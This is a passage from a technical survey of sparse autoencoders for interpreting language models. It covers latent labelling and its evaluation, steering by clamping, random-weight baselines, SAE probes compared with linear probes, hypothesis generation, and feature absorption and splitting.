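A low result could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples. To check, annotators compared texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

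Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and it also fell with width in seven other types of SAE. One known cause is absorption, in which a narrower latent fires in place of a general one. The true averages may well be lower, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out latents that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and those that stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. These two filters removed 79% of the latents in the widest dictionaries, so a rare latent, such as one for a little-known person, would probably not have been tested.

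### Labels for what a latent does

All of these tests concern when a latent fires. A label written from the texts that activate a latent may not describe how its dictionary direction affects the model. For example, a latent might fire at the end of "The capital of France is" and raise the probability of "Paris". It could be labeled "questions about France" for its input or "Paris" for its output.

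Templeton and colleagues tested how the Golden Gate Bridge latent affects Claude's output by clamping it, which means holding it at a fixed strength whatever the text. When they clamped it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The label came only from texts on which the latent fired, yet it predicted what happened in a conversation where the latent would not otherwise have fired. The experiment does not settle the objection about weak firings, because it tests the latent at a strength it never reaches on its own.

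Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derive output labels from the weights alone, with no text and no language model to write the description. They treat the dictionary direction $d_i$ as if it were the model's final activation and compute the score it would give to every token:

$$\ell_i = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before this matrix. The tokens with the highest scores serve as the label. For one latent in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, these tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

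Many latents have no such list. Liu and Deng count a latent as having a coherent token meaning if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's own embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model passed. These shares depend on thresholds they chose by inspection, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The pattern reversed when they compared encoder rows with *input* tokens. Latents in that model therefore mostly recognise words that are present in early layers and mostly promote words that come next in late layers. A latent that fails the test may still have a meaning, since a latent for sarcasm need not promote any particular words.

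Liu and Deng also found support for the output labels by deleting latents from running models. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took 100 latents per layer that had passed the test and set each to zero on a text where it fired strongly. They paired each with a latent that had failed the test but had a similar magnitude and fired at the same position. Deleting the latent with a token meaning changed the token score more in 88–100% of the pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for latents that had passed, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for those that had failed.

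### Editing a latent without losing the rest

Any experiment of this kind has to deal with the reconstruction error. Let $h$ be the original activation, $z$ the list of latent strengths, $D$ the matrix of dictionary directions and $b$ the decoder bias, so that

$$h = b + Dz + e$$

where $e$ is the error. Suppose a researcher changes the strengths from $z$ to $z'$. Passing $b + Dz'$ on to the next layer would make the intended change, but it would also throw away $e$, and the model's output might change for that reason alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose survey of 138 studies appeared in October 2026, recommend keeping the error:

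$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

If $z' = z$, this returns exactly $h$, so an edit that changes nothing has no effect.

The ReLU example from the previous section shows how much the result can depend on whether an edit preserves the error. The activation was (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Only the third latent fired, at strength 0.4, and the error was (0.96, 1.28). Setting that latent to zero and passing on the reconstruction gives (0, 0), so the latent seems to account for the whole activation. The error-preserving edit gives (0.96, 1.28), a change of only 0.4. Liu and Deng's deletions also preserved the error, since they subtracted only the latent's own contribution.

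Keeping the error does not guarantee that the model ever produces activations like $h'$ without intervention. Setting a latent to ten times its maximum almost certainly creates an activation that the model would never produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest using latent strengths that occur naturally, comparing the edit with random changes of the same size, and measuring effects on unrelated outputs.

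### Why a successful edit can still mislead

Even a well-controlled edit that changes the answer as predicted may do so through a different mechanism than the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with an artificial model whose activation has three coordinates. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0). The later layers ignore the first coordinate and add the other two, so the third coordinate alone makes the output 1 for A and 0 for B.

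Now suppose a researcher believes that the concept separating A from B lies along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. This direction does tell the two inputs apart, because it includes the first coordinate. The researcher copies A's value along $v$ into B:

$$h_B' = h_B + v\,v^\top(h_A - h_B) = (1, 1, 0)$$

The output changes from 0 to 1, as if the input had been A, but the third coordinate, which the model uses, is still 0. The edit took a signal from a coordinate that the later layers ignore and wrote it into the second coordinate, which they read but which was 0 for both inputs. This changed the output through a route that the model had not been using. Copying one coordinate at a time reveals the mistake, because only copying the third changes the output.

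The example shows only that this can happen, and Lamsiyah and colleagues do not claim that trained SAEs generally behave this way. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because deleting a latent that the model uses may change nothing, as with a probe's direction. Both problems apply to experiments that steer the Golden Gate Bridge latent or the latents that fire on names a model recognises.

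Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore grade evidence separately for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the latent | It fits selected activating texts | It predicts firing and silence on unseen texts | It also handles near misses and tells the latent from similar ones |
| The latent predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Good results on new data against a relevant baseline | Results that generalise, with equal supervision and checks for confounding |
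| The latent is part of the model's mechanism | It is active during the behaviour, or an edit without proper controls changes the behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Tests with changed meanings, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| The latent can control the model | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

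On this scale, the label of the Golden Gate Bridge latent has somewhat more than weak support. Claude 3 Opus rated texts on which the latent fired at all strengths, but not texts on which it did not fire. The clamping experiment is at best moderate evidence that the latent is part of the mechanism Claude normally uses to talk about the bridge.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A good score is more informative if a dictionary that has learned little scores worse. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that limited what training could change. The first kept the dictionary directions fixed at random values while the encoder was trained. The second let the directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third kept the encoder rows fixed at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

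The main experiments used the activations of Gemma 2 2B after layer 12, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. For BatchTopK dictionaries with about 160 active latents, the averages over three training runs were:

| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
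| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column shows how well a single latent, chosen using labelled examples, identifies a property such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether an edit can change one fact, such as the country the model gives for Paris, without changing another, such as the language it gives for the people there. On the labelling test, which used 200 latents per version, the dictionary with directions close to their random starting values scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

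Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Their results support this, but the first two "random" versions were not fully random, because the encoder could still learn. A label written from activating texts describes the encoder, so it is not so surprising that latents in these versions have good labels. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

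The second version is also less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Full training usually helped, though the differences were often small. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for the single-latent test and in 20 of 30 for editing.

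Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the results give further reason not to treat good reconstruction as evidence that an SAE has found the true features. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, as in real text. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including JumpReLU and BatchTopK, recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. It did not keep this advantage on Gemma, where partly random TopK dictionaries again came close to the trained one.

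Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of the method itself. They propose requiring new types of SAE to beat the partly random versions by a clear margin.

### Transformers with random weights

Those experiments used a trained language model, so anything the dictionaries found was present in a trained model's activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models that had learned little or nothing. One version was the model before training, another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a third kept the trained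 token vectors and randomised everything else. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector at every token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 random latents from each SAE, then scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smaller models. This fits Anthropic's earlier finding that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

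This probably happens because a transformer with random weights still produces similar activations each time the same word occurs. A latent can therefore fire on "bank" wherever it appears. The label "the word bank" is then correct and scores highly, but it describes a concept that was already in the text and that the model did not have to learn.

Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

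$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later latents represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it stayed lower and did not rise in this way. But high entropy does not prove abstraction, because the control also had high entropy, and its latents could hardly mean anything.

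Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more in trained models than in random ones, and that average label scores fail to reflect the difference. A good label for a single latent shows that some property of the text can be read from the latent's activation. Claiming that the model has learned that property also requires evidence that a random model would not give the same result.

There is such evidence for some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on the bridge's name in Chinese and Greek, and also on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. There is no reason to expect a model with random weights to produce similar activations for these inputs. Another latent that Templeton and colleagues describe fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on the name "bar" when that function adds numbers or calls another function that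 does, but not when the function multiplies them. When they clamped this latent to five times its maximum and asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

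## What a dictionary adds to a probe, and where a probe does better

The basketball probe in the first section needed a question and labelled names, and it gave one direction and one score. Training a dictionary requires neither a question nor labelled data, and it produces a list of latents with readable descriptions.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on this task and 112 others in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In Gemma 2 9B, a single latent distinguished basketball players from other athletes with an AUC of 0.943. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The latent's automatic label mentioned basketball teams and players, whereas a probe's direction comes with no description. But picking this latent out of 131,000 required labelled names, so a dictionary doesn't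 remove the need for labels when the question is already known.

### Probing through latents

An *SAE probe* is a classifier that reads latent strengths instead of the activation itself. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run each labelled text through the model, take the activation $x$ at the last token, and compute the latent strengths $f_i(x)$.
2. For each latent, compute the difference between its average strength on the positive examples $T_1$ and on the negative examples $T_0$:

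$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} f_i(x) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} f_i(x)\right|$$

3. Keep the set $I$ of the $k$ latents with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these $k$ strengths, as for an ordinary probe, but with a penalty proportional to $\sum_{i \in I} |w_i|$, which pushes the weights $w_i$ of unhelpful latents to zero.

The ranking in step 2 favours latents that fire strongly. Suppose one latent fires at strength 50 on 60% of basketball players and 50% of other athletes, while another fires at strength 2 on every basketball player and nobody else. The differences in mean activation are 5 and 2, so the first latent ranks higher even though the second separates the classes perfectly. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own use of the method,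 and adds that rescaling the latents helped Kantamneni and colleagues when $k$ was below 32 but was unnecessary for larger $k$.

### The test on 113 tasks

Researchers had good reason to expect SAE probes to help, at least when labels are scarce. An ordinary probe has to fit several thousand weights, one for each coordinate of the activation, while an SAE probe fits far fewer, for directions that often already match concepts.

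Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no tasks that ranged from naming the New York borough of a place to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For Gemma 2 9B they used JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 20, with 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents, and kept the top 16 or 128 latents. They compared these with five methods on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each method had ten settings to choose from.

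To test whether SAE probes are worth having, they imitated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score. They did this once with only the five baselines and once with the SAE probes added, then compared the AUC on separate test data. This avoids the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test set.

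With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. An extra option can make the result worse if its validation score overstates how well it does on new data. For example, an SAE probe might beat a baseline by 0.95 to 0.94 in validation but lose to it by 0.91 to 0.93 on new data. That is not the whole explanation, because SAE probes also had a lower average AUC in a direct comparison. The team favored the baselines by picking layer 20, where they did best, but favored the SAE probes by looking at test scores when choosing which dictionaries and values of $k$ to use.

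The team then made the tasks harder. SAE probes gained no meaningful advantage on average when the team cut the training set to as few as two examples, or when it varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. In a third test, the team flipped up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels would make validation data unreliable for choosing the best method, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again did worse on average.

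In the hard conditions, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on up to 40 tasks. This is weak evidence in its favour, because most methods had perfect validation scores when the training set was very small, and ties went to the SAE probe.

The team got similar results for all these conditions on Llama 3.1 8B, although the SAE probe clearly did better on a few tasks. The Llama results are weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because the dictionary came from Llama Scope, which had low fidelity in Qian and Scherrer's tests.

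Ordinary probes can also work with few positive examples if negative examples are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam detectors on Gemma 2 9B with 1 to 10 spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. On a benchmark of honest and dishonest answers, extra negative examples raised AUC by 0.055. The benefit did not clearly extend to text messages when the probes were trained on emails. AUC rose by only 0.012, and the probes detected fewer spam messages at a low false-alarm rate.

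### Shifted data and the "living room" latent

A probe is more useful if it still works on texts unlike those it was trained on. For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues altered the test texts, for example by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on the altered texts.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. It did not fire on the French phrase, and it fired less on translations into 14 other languages than on the English original. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, fired in several languages. Researchers therefore have to check for each latent whether a label such as "living rooms" refers to the concept or to the English words for it.

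The team also considered whether the probes had failed because they relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, it had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels sounded, and then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on two of the tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. The ranking was also not very reliable. On the "living room" task, the latent that o1 ranked last, labelled as being about scientific experiments, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences.

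### An advantage that depended on the baseline

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. For the SAE probes, they took each latent's maximum strength across all the tokens of a text, rather than its strength at the last token alone. For the baseline, they took the maximum of each coordinate of the activation. This puts the baseline at an unfair disadvantage, because single coordinates of the residual stream are not meaningful units.

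Kantamneni and colleagues showed how much this can matter. Using only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When SAE probes pooled latents over the whole text and the baselines still read only the last token, the share rose to 19.6%. The team then gave the baselines their own way to use the whole text, a probe that learns two vectors $q$ and $v$ and computes

$$s = \sum_t a_t\, v^\top x_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top x_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{q^\top x_u}}$$

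Here $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ reads the property from that token. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that pooled SAE classifiers beat baselines that read the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that both teams tried pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain their different conclusions. A comparison using the same model, data and classifier is needed to settle the disagreement.

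### Why a probe on the activation usually wins

The encoder computes latent strengths from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. They normally contain less because of the reconstruction error.

Another possible reason is that people's categories differ from the model's. A model may have no single feature for "appeared on the front page", so no dictionary could be expected to have a latent for it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows that probes can do better even without this mismatch. It uses artificial activations built from known features, so the task is to detect exactly the features that a good dictionary should contain. Ordinary probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and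 1 is perfect.) The probes had well over a million labelled activations, so this result applies only when labelled data is plentiful.

Latents can make a property easier to read when the activation encodes it only weakly. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared how well latents and raw MLP activations predict a language's family, syntax and sound system. In Llama 3.2 1B, latents did better on all three in the early layers, but raw activations did better in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, raw activations were better for family and syntax throughout, while latents were better for the sound system.

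### Finding out what a classifier relies on

A classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal which property it has learned, but the labels in a dictionary can help show this. Kantamneni and colleagues looked up the best single latent for each task. The one for telling human writing from ChatGPT's had an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led them to check the last token of each text, and they found that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A classifier trained on this data could therefore do well without learning anything about style. For headlines from the Obama years, the best latent had an AUC of 0.782 and a label about strings of numbers.

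The punctuation shortcut could also be found without a dictionary. When the team ran an ordinary logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, the probe also responded most strongly to punctuation. The dictionary's advantage was partly convenience, since labels for its latents were already easy to obtain. A dictionary can also separate several influences on a classifier, whereas a probe combines everything it relies on into one direction.

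The labels can also raise false alarms. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about researchers and scientific authors. Someone who read only the label would have suspected a shortcut, but more likely the label was wrong.

Latents also exposed errors in the data. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent fired on sentences labelled grammatical such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with the official label in 25% of cases. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, but on the disputed sentences the single latent agreed with the majority vote much more often. This makes sense because a probe trained on wrong labels partly learns the errors, while the autoencoder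 learned the latent without those labels. Both had about the same accuracy on the full test set, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

### Detecting a known concept and discovering an unknown one

After these and similar results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority, though the company later released Gemma Scope 2. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that they concern only detection, where the researcher names a concept first and then checks for it, such as whether a text mentions dogs. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept itself, such as what the headlines that people click on have in common. The concept is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have named it as the right one beforehand. Surprise, for example, is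 a familiar concept, but not everyone would have guessed that it predicts clicks.

The argument is strongest on unreliable latents. When a latent is used as a detector, every instance of the concept it misses is an error. When it only suggests a hypothesis, such as "surprising headlines get more clicks", researchers can label every headline for surprise by other means and test the hypothesis without the latent. This test exposes false hypotheses, but it can't reveal concepts that have no latent in the dictionary.

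Peng and colleagues mention some positive results for SAEs on known concepts, and do not claim that SAEs are useless there. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and considering an SAE when the same set of concepts will be used for many questions.

### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

The main evidence that SAEs are good at discovery comes from some of the same researchers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present a method called HypotheSAEs. They train a small TopK dictionary of roughly a thousand latents on text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text. They then fit a regression that predicts an outcome, such as clicks, from the latents, and adjust its penalty until exactly 20 latents have non-zero weights. GPT-4o writes three candidate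 labels for each of these latents, and the label that best predicts when the latent fires becomes a hypothesis.

This works only if the label predicts the outcome about as well as the latent does. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent fires and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text matches the label, and let the outcome $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. The predictive value of the latent is

$$S(Z) = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\bigr|$$

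and Movva and colleagues prove that

$$S(\hat{Z}) \geq S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{specificity},\ \text{sensitivity})}{\min\bigl(P(\hat{Z}=0),\ P(Z=0)\bigr)}$$

where specificity and sensitivity have the meanings given in the previous section. Suppose the outcome is 0.30 higher when a latent fires, and that the latent and its label each apply to 10% of texts. If specificity and sensitivity are both 0.9, the label is sure to be worth at least 0.19. If both are 0.7, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Good labels therefore matter as much as predictive latents.

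The team tried the method on pairs of news headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random, on restaurant reviews with star ratings, and on speeches in the US Congress. It compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and then labels the network's neurons. BERTopic groups texts into topics. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per data set, and GPT-4o-mini marked new texts for each one. The table gives the number that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests:

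| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The comparison with NLParam is the most relevant to the argument about discovery, because NLParam learns its neurons from the outcome, much as a probe does. It found about half as many significant hypotheses as HypotheSAEs. Cost limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 training texts, a small part of the reviews and speeches. The headlines are the fairest test because all the methods had the full training set, and the gap there was even wider. For the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, while NLParam cost about $70 and took about 15 hours. BERTopic cost $0.19.

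Most of the headline hypotheses are weak on their own. None had an AUC above 0.58, though all 20 together reached 0.69. Headlines that refer to being surprised or shocked tended to get more clicks, and headlines that ask the reader a question tended to get fewer. All 15 significant hypotheses stayed significant alongside five from an earlier study of the same headlines, so they added to what was already known. On the reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better, but it used hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restate the rating.

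Later work extends the method. A latent may predict clicks only because it tracks a headline's topic, so *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for variables the researcher chooses, such as topic, when selecting latents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) first uses latents to find cues of AI writing, then builds classifiers from those cues to detect it.

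### Comparing language models through their texts

Discovery can also start from a difference between two language models. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, looked for kinds of words that one model predicts better than another. They represented each word in its context by a vector of 770 numbers,

$$x_w = (e_w,\ p_1(w),\ p_2(w))$$

where $e_w$ is a 768-number embedding from a third model, Longformer, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models gave to the word. They gave the probabilities extra weight so that the dictionary would not ignore them, and trained a BatchTopK SAE with 3,000 latents on about 80 million words. They kept only latents whose top words showed a clear difference between the two models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label them.

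The method finds differences between models that an average score doesn't show. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicts text worse overall than the base version, with a perplexity of 13.9 against 9.9 (lower is better). But 17 of the 26 latents that distinguished the two marked contexts where the chat version predicted better, including conversational phrases.

The evidence for BehaviorBox is weaker than for HypotheSAEs. Tjuatja and Neubig relied mostly on reading the results and did not compare the method with another way of finding such differences. They used a statistical test only to check whether a model also writes more of what it predicts better. They picked eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and compared 500 texts from each of two models. Six of the eight differences were significant at the 5% level, but only three would remain significant after correcting for the eight comparisons.

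Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fed texts to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of a sparse autoencoder's 65,536 latents fired anywhere in each text. They compared these records for several models' answers to the same prompts and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. Asking a language model to find such differences cost two to eight times as much and found smaller ones on average.

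In another test, they hid ten texts with an artificial pattern, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The latents revealed the pattern, while a language model found or missed it depending on the order of the texts. The latents' existing labels were not good enough for the model comparisons, so they had to write new labels for the top 200 latents.

### Whether a finding is about a model or about texts

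Most of these discovery studies use the dictionary to read texts, and their findings don't concern the model it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that they learned something about Grok-4's answers from Llama's latents, but nothing about Grok-4's activations. For such work it doesn't matter whether Llama uses a latent in its own computation, because researchers can check the finding against the texts.

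A dictionary can also let people explore a model's concepts without a preset question. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, arranged 36,864 latents of the small model SmolLM2 on a zoomable map. They found, for example, a rare latent for dashes and list markers inside a large group for punctuation. The map places latents by the wording of their labels, so a bad label puts a latent in the wrong place. The paper describes one example of the map's use and doesn't compare it with simpler ways of searching.

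| Study | What the SAE learned from | What the findings describe |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | activations of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | what a classifier can read from these models' activations |
| Movva and colleagues | text embeddings | headlines, reviews and speeches |
| Tjuatja and Neubig | Longformer embeddings and two models' word probabilities | which words each model predicts better |
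| Jiang and colleagues | activations of Llama 3.3 70B | texts, including other models' answers |
| Marcílio-Jr and Eler | activations of SmolLM2 | the latents of SmolLM2 |

Peng and colleagues' best example of discovery inside a model comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used a close relative of the SAE. They gave a language model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions on the model supported that reading. A probe for "rabbit" might have detected the plan too, but only if someone had thought to look for that word.

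## How finely a dictionary divides concepts, and whether the divisions are real

In Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million latents, one latent stands for San Francisco. The 4-million dictionary has two latents in its place, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven. Researchers call this *splitting*. The narrower latents fire on more specific texts, and their dictionary directions lie close to the original's. Some new latents don't come from splitting. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes, and the smallest has nothing similar.

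It isn't clear whether Claude itself distinguishes eleven things here or whether training a wider dictionary has split one concept into eleven. Sometimes the difference hardly matters. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for an upper-case "L". Someone who wants a single "starts with L" latent can use the two together. A general latent that seems to cover a whole concept but misses some cases causes more trouble.

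### Why training silences a general latent

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the general one may not. This is called *absorption*, and the sparsity penalty encourages it.

Suppose the model represents "starts with L" by a direction $f_L$ and "lion" by a direction $f_{\text{lion}}$, both of length one and at right angles. The activation at "lamp" contains $f_L$, and the activation at "lion" is $f_L + f_{\text{lion}}$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

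| | "Starts with L" latent | "Lion" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder row | $f_L - \delta f_{\text{lion}}$ | $f_{\text{lion}}$ |
| Dictionary direction | $f_L$ | $f_{\text{lion}} + \delta f_L$ |
| Strength on "lamp" | 1 | 0 |
| Strength on "lion" | $1 - \delta$ | 1 |

The reconstruction of "lion" is exact for every $\delta$:

$$(1-\delta)\,f_L + (f_{\text{lion}} + \delta f_L) = f_L + f_{\text{lion}}$$

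However, the strengths on "lion" add up to $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$. The general latent then does not activate on "lion", and the direction of the "lion" latent represents both "lion" and "starts with L". The proof uses a penalty that ignores the length of the directions. If each strength is multiplied by the length of its direction, the total is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. A penalty on the number of active latents also favours absorption, since one latent is active on "lion" instead of two.

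Splitting can happen for the same reason. If every common word that starts with L gets its own latent, each of these latents can include some of $f_L$, leaving little of it for the general latent to represent.

In a real model, feature strengths vary, which limits absorption but doesn't prevent it. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data in which the general feature's strength varied around 1. When the general and specific features both had a strength of 1, the general latent fired at only 0.22. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent did not fire. The specific latent adds the general direction in a fixed proportion, so the general latent fires only when that contribution falls short. A reader who looked at the general latent's strongest examples would not notice anything wrong.

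### The word "short"

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activation at the word and compared it with the most similar latent in each of Google's dictionaries for that model. None of the dictionaries had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did.

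In one dictionary at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 adds on other words.

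Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the correct letter's score far more than zeroing any other latent did. The team then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and zeroed the latent again, this time with no significant effect. So Gemma used the information that "short" starts with S, but in the dictionary that information was part of a latent that anyone would label "the word short".

The team measured this with an *absorption rate*. This is the share of words correctly assigned to a letter by the probe that meet two conditions: none of the dictionary's latents for that letter fires, and one other latent points partly in the probe's direction and has by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate rose as dictionaries got wider and as fewer latents were active. The team also found absorption in L1 and TopK SAEs that it trained on two other models. These rates are probably underestimates,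 because they leave out cases where the general latent fires weakly or where several latents together replace it.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to Gemma 2 2B at layer 12. The rate was 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents, of which 40 were active on average. This dictionary also needed an average of three latents per letter to capture what a better-organised dictionary captured with one.

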